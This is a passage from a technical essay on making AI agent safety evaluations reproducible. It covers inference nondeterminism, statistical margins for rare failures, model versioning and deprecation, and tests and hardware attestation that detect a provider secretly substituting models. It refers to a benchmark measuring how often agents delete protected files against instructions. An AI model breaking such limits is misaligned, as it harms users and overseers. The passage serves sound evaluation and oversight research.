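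The finding about counterfactual replay is weaker still. The program checks only some of the conditions and never tries to rerun a decision. One item it checks can't score higher than "partial", which counts as a failure, so apparently no log could have passed.

The list of missing items is more useful than the score, because the two public logs have the same score but one doesn't identify any scorer and the other has gaps in its raw messages. Solozobov also compared two versions of a synthetic customer-service conversation with the same recorded outcome. Adding the exact model version, the scorer, a monitor and the scores raised sufficiency from 0.542 to 0.667. A lab could run a check like this before publishing a package, while it can still add missing items.

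### A cache shared between labs

By default, Inspect stores its cache with one user's files. lmms-eval can merge the results of several runs into a shared cache, which suits a team whose members trust each other. If a developer and an outside evaluator shared a cache, each would need a reason to trust the other's entries.

Every entry would need to record its provenance, including the declared inputs, the time, the lab that made the request and the model name the provider returned. The lab would also have to sign the entry cryptographically so others could detect any later change. Nian and colleagues, quoted by Solozobov, observe that agent records are "seldom protected against silent modification".

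A lab can sign an invented response, so a signature doesn't show that the response came from the model. Since early October, Inspect has logged the ID that the provider assigns to each request, so a provider that kept its own records could confirm that the request took place. This would be little use when a developer evaluates its own model, because the developer would be confirming its own entries.

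Honest mistakes are probably a more common danger. When labs run an evaluation separately, a fault at one lab tends to show up as a disagreement. If they share a cache, everyone who reuses a faulty entry gets the same wrong result, and the agreement looks reassuring. Bernstein's *Cache policy*, from a small open-source project for running groups of agents, describes a way to limit the damage. The software records which results depend on which entries, so that when someone revokes a bad entry, the software can also revoke everything derived from it. The cache would also have to stop using a retracted record to answer requests, so just flagging the record, as Every Eval Ever does, wouldn't be enough.

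Selective entries are harder to detect because each one can be genuine. Suppose a developer runs the deletion test ten times on a model whose true violation rate is 4 per cent, and shares only the run with the lowest rate. If the 500 attempts in each run are independent, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten rates will typically be around 2.7 per cent. Every response in that run would be authentic, and other labs could replay it perfectly.

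To guard against this, the shared cache could issue a run identifier before each evaluation starts and list it publicly with the evaluation's fingerprint and the planned number of epochs. An identifier without a result would show that the run had failed or that someone had withheld the result. A lab could still run the evaluation privately first and register only when it expected a good score. If an outside lab were testing a developer's model, the developer's count of requests could reveal the extra runs, but nobody outside the developer would have such a count for the developer's own tests.

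## Random variation between identical runs

If a second lab empties the cache and reruns an evaluation with the same declared inputs, it will almost always get different transcripts and often a different score. This is a possible objection to packaging, since checking every input seems pointless if the output changes anyway. How serious the objection is depends on the source and size of the variation.

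### Four sources of variation

Some of the variation is deliberate. At a temperature above zero, the software samples each token, so two runs can diverge at any token. Rounding errors on the machines running the model can also change an answer, even at temperature zero.

Tools and environments change too. A web search returns different pages from one week to the next, and a command may time out on a busy machine. Even the prompt for a plain question can change. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the same models on different GPUs, the processors that run most language models, and noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the new date alone made the outputs differ on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts, which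 looked just like hardware noise. Hashing the text the model received, rather than only the dataset, would have revealed the change.

The last source of variation is the judge. A lab can measure how much variation the judge adds by having the judge score the same stored transcripts twice. Shi et al. (2026) did this in *Open-Endedness Bench* for a test of how agents reason during research tasks, and rescoring typically changed a count by only one or two. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times and traced about 60 per cent of the variation in its overall score to whether the finished work passed formal checks. Differences in the judge's scores contributed less. Both benchmarks gave the judge fairly concrete things to look for, so a judge with a vaguer rubric might vary more.

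### How other people's traffic changes an answer

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 also gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

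A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Many of these operations add up long lists of numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up the whole list for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each list between several cores and then combine their subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

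Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If the same set of requests arrived again, the server would produce identical outputs, but each user controls only their own request.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that identical runs differ because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. It argues that this order has almost no effect, because the operations that produce a model's answer rarely depend on it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found an exception in certain kernels for models with compressed weights. These kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so repeated runs differed even under fixed conditions.

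Rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". The probabilities were 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another, so the model picked the other word. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million tokens and found that the leading candidate was at most about a tenth more probable than the runner-up in about 1 per cent of cases.

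Long answers therefore diverge far more often than short ones. If rounding flips one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer has a 63 per cent chance of containing a flip, and a 5,000-token answer has a 99 per cent chance. After the first flip, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured this variation by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

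The lab then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

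### Deterministic serving

Other developers adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models. The mode slows SGLang by 34 per cent on average. It also works above temperature zero, because the software calculates the random numbers for each token from a seed that the user supplies. The same prompt and seed therefore always give the same sample, so a lab that runs the model itself can make its sampling repeatable by publishing its seeds.

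By September 2026, vLLM, another widely used program, also had a batch-invariant mode, and DeepSeek had built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for DeepSeek-V4, according to Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*. Everyday use seems to have lagged behind. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic serving as largely confined to debugging and verification. It attributed this to the slowdown for other users, since a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 per cent.

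That slowdown is shrinking. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep most of the fast kernels and fix only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Developers also have their own reason to want deterministic software, because small numerical mismatches between the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains on them can make reinforcement learning collapse.

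A deterministic rerun is useful for checking a package, because if the outputs differ, something undeclared has changed. But it doesn't measure how often an agent misbehaves, since the same seed gives the same attempt. A lab should first confirm that it can reproduce a few seeded attempts exactly, and then run many more with new seeds to measure the rate of misbehavior.

### Other hardware

A batch-invariant kernel fixes only one cause of numerical differences. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two small models, changing the batch, how the server split long prompts, and what work it reused from earlier requests. They compared the raw numbers from which the software calculates each token's probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. Not every mismatch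 would change a word, but a lab can't assume that a mode that works on one model will work on another.

Changing the hardware has a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

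Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated the variation by calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Cooper and colleagues used their own kernels to fix the order of addition across three generations of GPU. With ordinary software, the answer text differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems. With their kernels, the texts matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and differed on one problem in the twelfth. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on one GPU at a time, whereas frontier models are much larger and run across many GPUs.

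Most deterministic systems offer weaker guarantees. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results only within one deployment, and counts each type of GPU as a separate deployment. Labs that can get the same hardware may be able to use ordinary software instead. Cankaya found that it produced identical bits, even on different physical cards at different hosting companies, when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were all fixed. A package can record most of these settings once. The batch size changes as the server runs, but logging it takes only one number for each pass through the model.

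### How far apart two labs can be

When exact agreement isn't available, two labs can still ask whether their scores differ by more than chance allows. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an agent breaks the rules in scenario *i* on a single attempt. If *n* scenarios are fixed, each lab runs *K* epochs and the attempts are independent, the variance of a lab's score is

Var(score) = *v* / (*nK*),  where *v* = mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

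The difference between two labs has twice this variance. The scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ therefore agree statistically, at the 95 per cent level, if

|*s*₁ − *s*₂| ≤ 1.96 √(2*v* / *nK*)

Suppose the agent has a 20 per cent chance of a violation in each of 100 scenarios like those in the file-deletion test. Then *v* is 0.16, and two labs that run one epoch each can differ by about 11 percentage points by chance, so one might report 15 per cent and the other 25. If each lab runs ten epochs, the margin falls to about 3.5 points.

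The average rate isn't enough to calculate the margin, because the same 20 per cent can arise in different ways:

| Where the violations occur | Margin, 1 epoch | Margin, 5 epochs | Margin, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance in every scenario | 11.1 points | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% chance in 40 scenarios, none in the rest | 8.8 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Certain in 20 scenarios, none in the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

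In the bottom row, any difference would mean that something had changed. The usual formula uses only the average score, so it would allow a difference of up to 11 points in all three cases and would have hidden a real problem in the third.

A single lab can't tell these cases apart with only one epoch. With several epochs, it can estimate *v* from how often each scenario's result changes. Two labs with one epoch each can use the share of scenarios on which they disagree, which is about 2*v* if they are running the same test. Both methods require results for individual scenarios.

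The formula applies to numerical noise as well as deliberate sampling. Random variation would be greatest if a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 AIME problems was answered correctly, and the standard deviation of the score would then be 9.1 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues measured almost exactly that for one model at temperature zero, where the variation came from rounding differences.

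### Measurements on agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study tested three models with two agent scaffolds, running each setup ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a published improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run may be luck.

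One of their agents solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every problem, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. The lower figure suggests that its results on many problems were fairly predictable, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the agents consistent. It also lowered one model's average from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, so a lab that chose temperature zero for reproducibility would have measured a much weaker agent.

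Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and defined a measure of outcome consistency:

*C* = mean of (2*pᵢ* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at each task scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time at each task scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and newer models weren't reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Since *C* equals 1 − 4*v*, a lab checking another lab's score can use *C* to calculate how far the two scores may differ by chance. The published values slightly overstate consistency because they come from only five runs per task, so the allowed difference should be a little larger.

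Variation tends to concentrate in some tasks. In *AgentLens*, 15 of 32 test cases passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 gave mixed results. Extra epochs are most useful on cases with mixed results. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run simulated businesses, 35 per cent of the variation in final wealth occurred between runs of the same model. The model with the highest average lost money in one of its ten runs, and a buyer might care more about that loss than about the average.

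Rankings can be steadier than scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight coding agents three times, and the first, second and last places never changed, although the scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, resampled the prompts in a study of eight models and found less stable rankings. The worst model stayed last in 99 per cent of the samples, but the top two kept their places in only 68 per cent and the middle four in fewer than half. A conclusion such as "this model is the worst" may therefore still hold after a rerun that changes the order of the other models.

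Evaluators also have to decide which runs to count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes infrastructure failures, such as a crashed sandbox, so that the result reflects only the agent. This is risky in a safety test because the agent may have caused the crash. Two labs that classified such crashes differently would get different rates from identical behavior.

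### Rare failures

A 20 per cent violation rate is easy to measure, but many of the failures that matter most for safety are probably far rarer, and a few epochs are of little use for measuring those. An agent that breaks the rules on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 attempts without a violation. Two labs could therefore test the same agent correctly, and one could easily report a violation while the other reported none.

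If *N* independent attempts produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*N*. Seeing no failures in 500 attempts therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.6 per cent at that confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 300 epochs of 100 scenarios.

Comparing two rare rates is harder still. Suppose a fault in one lab's harness doubles the violation rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each lab needs about 80 attempts if the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, but about 23,500 if it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

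Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. They note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Test flights alone couldn't establish that, since it would take about three billion hours without an accident. Nuclear regulators also model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. AI evaluators can't yet do the equivalent for a language model, so they have to rely more on tests that look for the worst cases. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users would encounter it.

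### Showing that two results agree

When two labs have done few runs, the lack of a statistically significant difference between their scores doesn't show that the scores agree, though labs often conclude that it does. A lab could make that conclusion more likely by running fewer tests. Suppose two labs run the 100 scenarios once each and get violation rates of 20 and 28 per cent. The difference isn't significant, but the 95 per cent interval for it runs from about −4 to 20 points, so the results fit a true gap of 16 points as well as they fit no gap.

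An equivalence test avoids this. The labs first declare a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the results agree only if the data rule that out. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) says this "shifts the burden of proof". The standard method, called two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within the margin.

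Suppose the margin is 5 points and every scenario has a 20 per cent chance of a violation. If each lab runs one epoch, the interval extends about 9 points either way, so the labs would fail the test even with identical scores. If each runs ten, the interval extends about 3 points, and they would pass if their scores were within 2 points of each other. Each lab needs 11 epochs for an 80 per cent chance of passing when there is no real difference, or 69 if the margin is 2 points.

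Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference in performance would be acceptable. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The versions disagreed on almost 18 per cent of the problems, but most of these differences cancelled out, so their scores were only 0.58 points apart. Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the versions were within 2 points of each other. That is probably too few, because the formula allows for error in only one direction. It is meant to give an 80 per cent chance of passing, but the real chance is about 60 per cent, and reaching 80 would take roughly 3,800 problems.

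A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean and allowed a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models did detectably better in one language, but by less than 5 points, so they still passed. That margin would be far too wide for a safety test with a violation rate of 4 per cent, because a second lab could report 10 per cent and still count as agreeing. The margin should depend on the decision that the score informs, and the package should state it before anyone runs the test. A regulator who worries mainly about hidden danger might test only whether the second lab's rate could be much higher than the published one.

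### What NIST's mixed models add

The calculations so far treat each scenario separately. NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, uses generalized linear mixed models, which analyze all the questions and AI models together. In a simple version, the probability *pᵢⱼ* that model *j* answers question *i* correctly depends on the model's ability *aⱼ* and the question's difficulty *dᵢ*:

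log[*pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)] = *aⱼ* − *dᵢ*

The method assumes that the questions' difficulties come from a common distribution. It uses results from every AI model to estimate them, which is partly why it can give narrower intervals for performance on similar questions in general.

The publication also separates two kinds of variation. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives as an example two question sets on which models averaged about 83 per cent. One set asks about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across attempts than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another than it did between logic questions.

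When labs rerun the same questions, they need to allow only for inconsistency on each question. Labs that write their own must also allow for differences between questions, so their scores can be further apart without conflicting. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers give another reason to report results by task: a developer can try to fix an agent that always fails the same tasks, while unpredictable failures are harder to address.

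An evaluator could add a term for the lab to the equation. If several labs tested many models, this term would show whether one lab's harness consistently produced higher scores. The method needs more assumptions than simple averages, but it provides ways to check some of them. It is less useful when two labs test one new model on a small private set of tasks, because there are no other models' results to draw on.

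### The comparison with simulation

Simulations vary between runs too, as the spread of about 10 K in the alloy Sim2L's results showed. Molecular dynamics is also chaotic, so a rounding difference in one atom's position grows until two runs follow different paths. Materials scientists can tolerate this because they usually want averages over many atoms and time steps, such as a temperature, which are much more stable than the path of an individual atom.

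An agent's attempt at a task often ends in a single yes or no, and one early token can determine the result. A simulation partly averages out random variation within one run, but an evaluator has to repeat whole attempts to get an average. The difference is mainly in how much computation is needed. The melting-point tool's confidence interval covers only a single run, so it can miss the spread between runs, which an evaluation with ten epochs measures directly.

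Random variation therefore isn't a good reason to reject packages for common behaviors, but it rules out requiring exact agreement in general, especially for models on someone else's servers. A package can instead specify the number of epochs and how far results may differ, and require results for each task.

But more epochs won't remove a systematic difference. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same model outputs, the score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. Two labs with different extraction rules could run 100 epochs each and only become more certain of their conflicting scores. Checking inputs is therefore worthwhile even when outputs vary, because it removes differences that averaging can't.

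The objection is strongest for rare failures, because few labs could do enough runs to confirm a published rate. Packages may help a little by making it safer to combine results. Ten labs that each ran 3,000 independent attempts without a failure could together rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000, but only if they all ran the same test on the same model.

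## Models that cannot be included in the package

Simulation scientists can easily ensure they all use the same model, because a package can include it or download it, as the melting-point Sim2L does. A package for evaluating a closed model can contain only the model's name and the address of a company's server, and the company decides which model handles requests sent there.

### What can change behind a name

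The most obvious change is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. But the company, or a hosting firm that serves an open model, can also keep the weights and change how the server uses them. Any of these changes could alter the result of the file-deletion test:

| What changes | Possible effect on the deletion test |
|---|---|
| The version that an alias points to | A different model takes the test |
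| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) | The agent makes more mistakes on long tasks |
| Context length | The instruction to leave the folder alone drops out of the agent's history |
| Chat template (the code that turns a conversation into one marked-up text) | The model confuses a tool's output with the user's instructions |
| Hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider adds) | A line about handling files carefully lowers the violation rate |
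| Safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks some requests | Refusals replace violations |

Hosts have a financial reason to quantise models, because a quantised model needs fewer GPUs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Some of these changes are unintended. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also lists bugs in the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and badly configured chat templates. It considers evaluators who host a model themselves particularly at risk, so downloading the weights doesn't remove the problem.

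### What a snapshot name promises

UK AISI warns Inspect users that a name such as "gpt-5.5" may refer to different versions over time, and recommends an explicitly versioned name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". This isn't always possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that its behavior stays consistent, but the only name it lists for that model is "gpt-6-astra". An evaluator can't tell from the name alone whether OpenAI might update the model behind it.

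A date in a model's name doesn't reliably show that the name refers to a fixed snapshot, either. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates with its Claude 4.6 models, and that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. The similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated version of that model. In May 2025, Google pointed the dated name "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" to a newer version. The interface for the deletion test accepts only exact snapshots. Its software would need an up-to-date list of each developer's naming rules, because checking for a date would reject some valid names and accept some that can be pointed to a different version.

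Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID won't change. The promise doesn't cover the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic says updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Differences that are minor for most customers could matter a great deal in a safety test. If Anthropic tightened a classifier between two labs' runs, both labs could correctly report that the safeguards were on and still get different numbers of refusals. A package should therefore record the date and time of each run, and the version of the safeguards if the developer discloses it.

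Settings can also disappear. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones, top-p and top-k, in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, version 2026-10-21 of its API (the interface through which programs send requests) rejects any request that includes them. Earlier versions still accept them for older models. A package that sets the temperature to 0.7 might therefore run on one API version and fail on the next, even with the same model, so the API version should be one of the package's declared inputs.

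### When a developer withdraws the model

Even a fixed snapshot eventually stops answering. Anthropic's deprecation page, OpenAI's deprecation policy and Google's release notes describe different arrangements:

| Developer | Minimum notice | Requests after withdrawal | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fail | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fail, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | No commitment in the policy |
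| Google | None stated in the notes | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others | No commitment in the notes |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

In practice, a second lab has little more than a year to rerun an evaluation. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Some Claude models may last longer on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which set their own retirement schedules. Testing software can also become unavailable. OpenAI's hosted evaluation service is due to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a package built on it would lose its harness as well as the model.

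For reproduction, a failed request is better than one redirected to another model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lab that tested the model in September and another that reran the package in November would have tested different models under the same name. The replacement isn't always closely related to the original. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's notices, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. The package could check the developer's retirement list before each run and stop if the model is on it.

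Keeping a retired model's weights makes it possible to test the model later. Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that it uses heavily in-house. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other labs. But a lab can't query weights in storage, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. So far it has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, researchers can still request API access to it, but the company doesn't promise the same for other models.

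Developers could help evaluators by agreeing to bring back a retired model for a few days when someone disputes a safety result about it. They would have to preserve the serving software, system prompt and classifiers along with the weights, because the weights might behave differently in a new system.

### Same weights, different providers

Several companies serve the same open models, so anyone can compare them to see how much serving can affect results. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems through many providers. Most scored about 93 per cent, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80 per cent and CompactifAI, which compresses models, scored about 37 per cent. Microsoft traced its lower score to an old version of the vLLM engine that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium. An evaluator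 using Azure could have declared "high" in a package and passed every check on the inputs, but still tested the model at medium.

Smaller differences are common. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

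More recently, *API-TAIL* (2026) classified 36 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Ten used weights of about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The other 26 had none of these known deviations but could still differ in undocumented settings. The researchers had earlier found that even a model developer's official endpoint applied a penalty to discourage repetition. These figures describe how the endpoints were set up, not how much the setup would change a safety score.

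### Tests that detect a changed model

A lab can look for such changes by testing the outputs. The method in *API-TAIL* requires a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the endpoint, collects the responses, and uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each response is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. For a whole response, the score is

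*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the claimed model would typically produce a total surprisal of 60 with a standard deviation of 8, a response with a total of 90 scores 3.75.

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature or system prompt, which makes all its responses somewhat more or less surprising. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the same procedure on responses from the local copy under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and chooses a number high enough that each configuration would rarely fail.

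The researchers mainly wanted to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged any of the 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

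But with the provider's default settings and longer answers, the test almost always missed the older Qwen3.6-27B when the model's developer served it. When this substitute answered a tenth of requests, the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. When it answered a quarter, the test caught it only 7 per cent of the time. The test caught the same model 69 per cent of the time when another company served it. A pass is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly if the likely replacement is a closely related model.

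Outside evaluators don't have a closed model's weights, so to detect changes they have to compare the endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. The method needs only the output text and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods.

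A low temperature makes these prompts very sensitive. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by Δ, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one over the other at temperature *T* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*))

Suppose the tokens are tied, and a small update to the model gives one of them a lead of 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and an evaluator would need about 12,500 requests for an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99.3 per cent, and ten requests would usually be enough.

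The test loses this sensitivity when a company removes the temperature setting. Batch effects could also change how a tie is broken and cause a false alarm, so the evaluator should measure how the endpoint varies over several days before relying on the test.

Another weakness of special prompts, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), is that a dishonest provider could recognize them and send only those requests to the right model. The paper's method uses ordinary prompts and open weights, and one experiment tests whether it can detect a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b served in place of the original. In the *API-TAIL* comparison, however, an adapted version of that method never detected a substitute that answered a tenth of the requests.

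A provider could also switch models partway through an agent's run, and identity tests before and after the evaluation wouldn't show which model produced a given step. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies how a model that takes over a conversation can pick up the previous model's identifying traits. According to its ethics statement, a dishonest reseller could use this to hide a substitution by switching late and keeping the original model's text in the history.

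Even a clear positive result shows only that the outputs have changed. New weights, heavier quantisation or an extra line in the system prompt could each cause the same result, and the evaluator would have to ask the developer which one was responsible. The size of the change also doesn't indicate whether the safety result still holds. The output for a border input could flip after an update that didn't change how the agent treats protected files, while a new classifier that acts only on dangerous requests might not affect the test prompts at all.

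These tests are still small enough to include in a package. The first lab could send a few hundred identity prompts on the day of its evaluation and publish the responses. A second lab would need those responses to compare with the ones it gets from the closed model later.

### Proving which model ran with hardware

Stronger evidence requires the developer's help. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a processor isolates a program even from the machine's owner. A developer could use one to show which model answered without releasing the weights:

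1. The developer publishes one hash of the weights and another of the program that serves them.
2. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the program hashes the weights.
3. The processor signs a report of the program's hash with a key that its manufacturer built in. The report also vouches for the program's connection key, and the program sends the hash of the weights.
4. The evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.
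5. The evaluator sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, so nothing outside it can answer instead.

This process is called attestation. If the program includes the chat template, the system prompt and the classifiers, its hash covers those too. But a hash shows only that the program hasn't changed, so someone the evaluator trusts has to read the code and confirm that it hashes the weights and sends every prompt to the model.

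Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that running a model in a protected environment slowed most typical requests by less than 7 per cent. The largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, was hardly slowed at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. Hosting companies have since offered larger open models in protected environments. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that runs benchmarks on Llama 3.1 while hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. This approach could help with safety tests that have to stay secret.

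The main weakness of attestation is physical access. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestation reports. The attacker needs to open the server, which rules out most outsiders but not an AI developer that runs its own data centre. Attestation would therefore be more convincing if someone other than the developer controlled the building where the server is kept.

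### Proving it with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. After the model answers a prompt, the developer's software expresses the whole calculation as a huge system of equations. It then generates a proof that weights matching the commitment produce this output from this prompt. The evaluator can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

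The evaluator has to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into equations. The developer must publish the commitment before the evaluation, because otherwise it could commit to whichever model did best. If the model samples its answers, the proof has to cover the random numbers, or the developer could generate many answers and submit the safest.

The obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Some open models now have a trillion parameters. Even at 13 billion, proving the deletion test would be impractical. Its 500 attempts, at 30 steps each, make 15,000 model calls, and at 15 minutes per call the proofs would take about 156 days on one machine.

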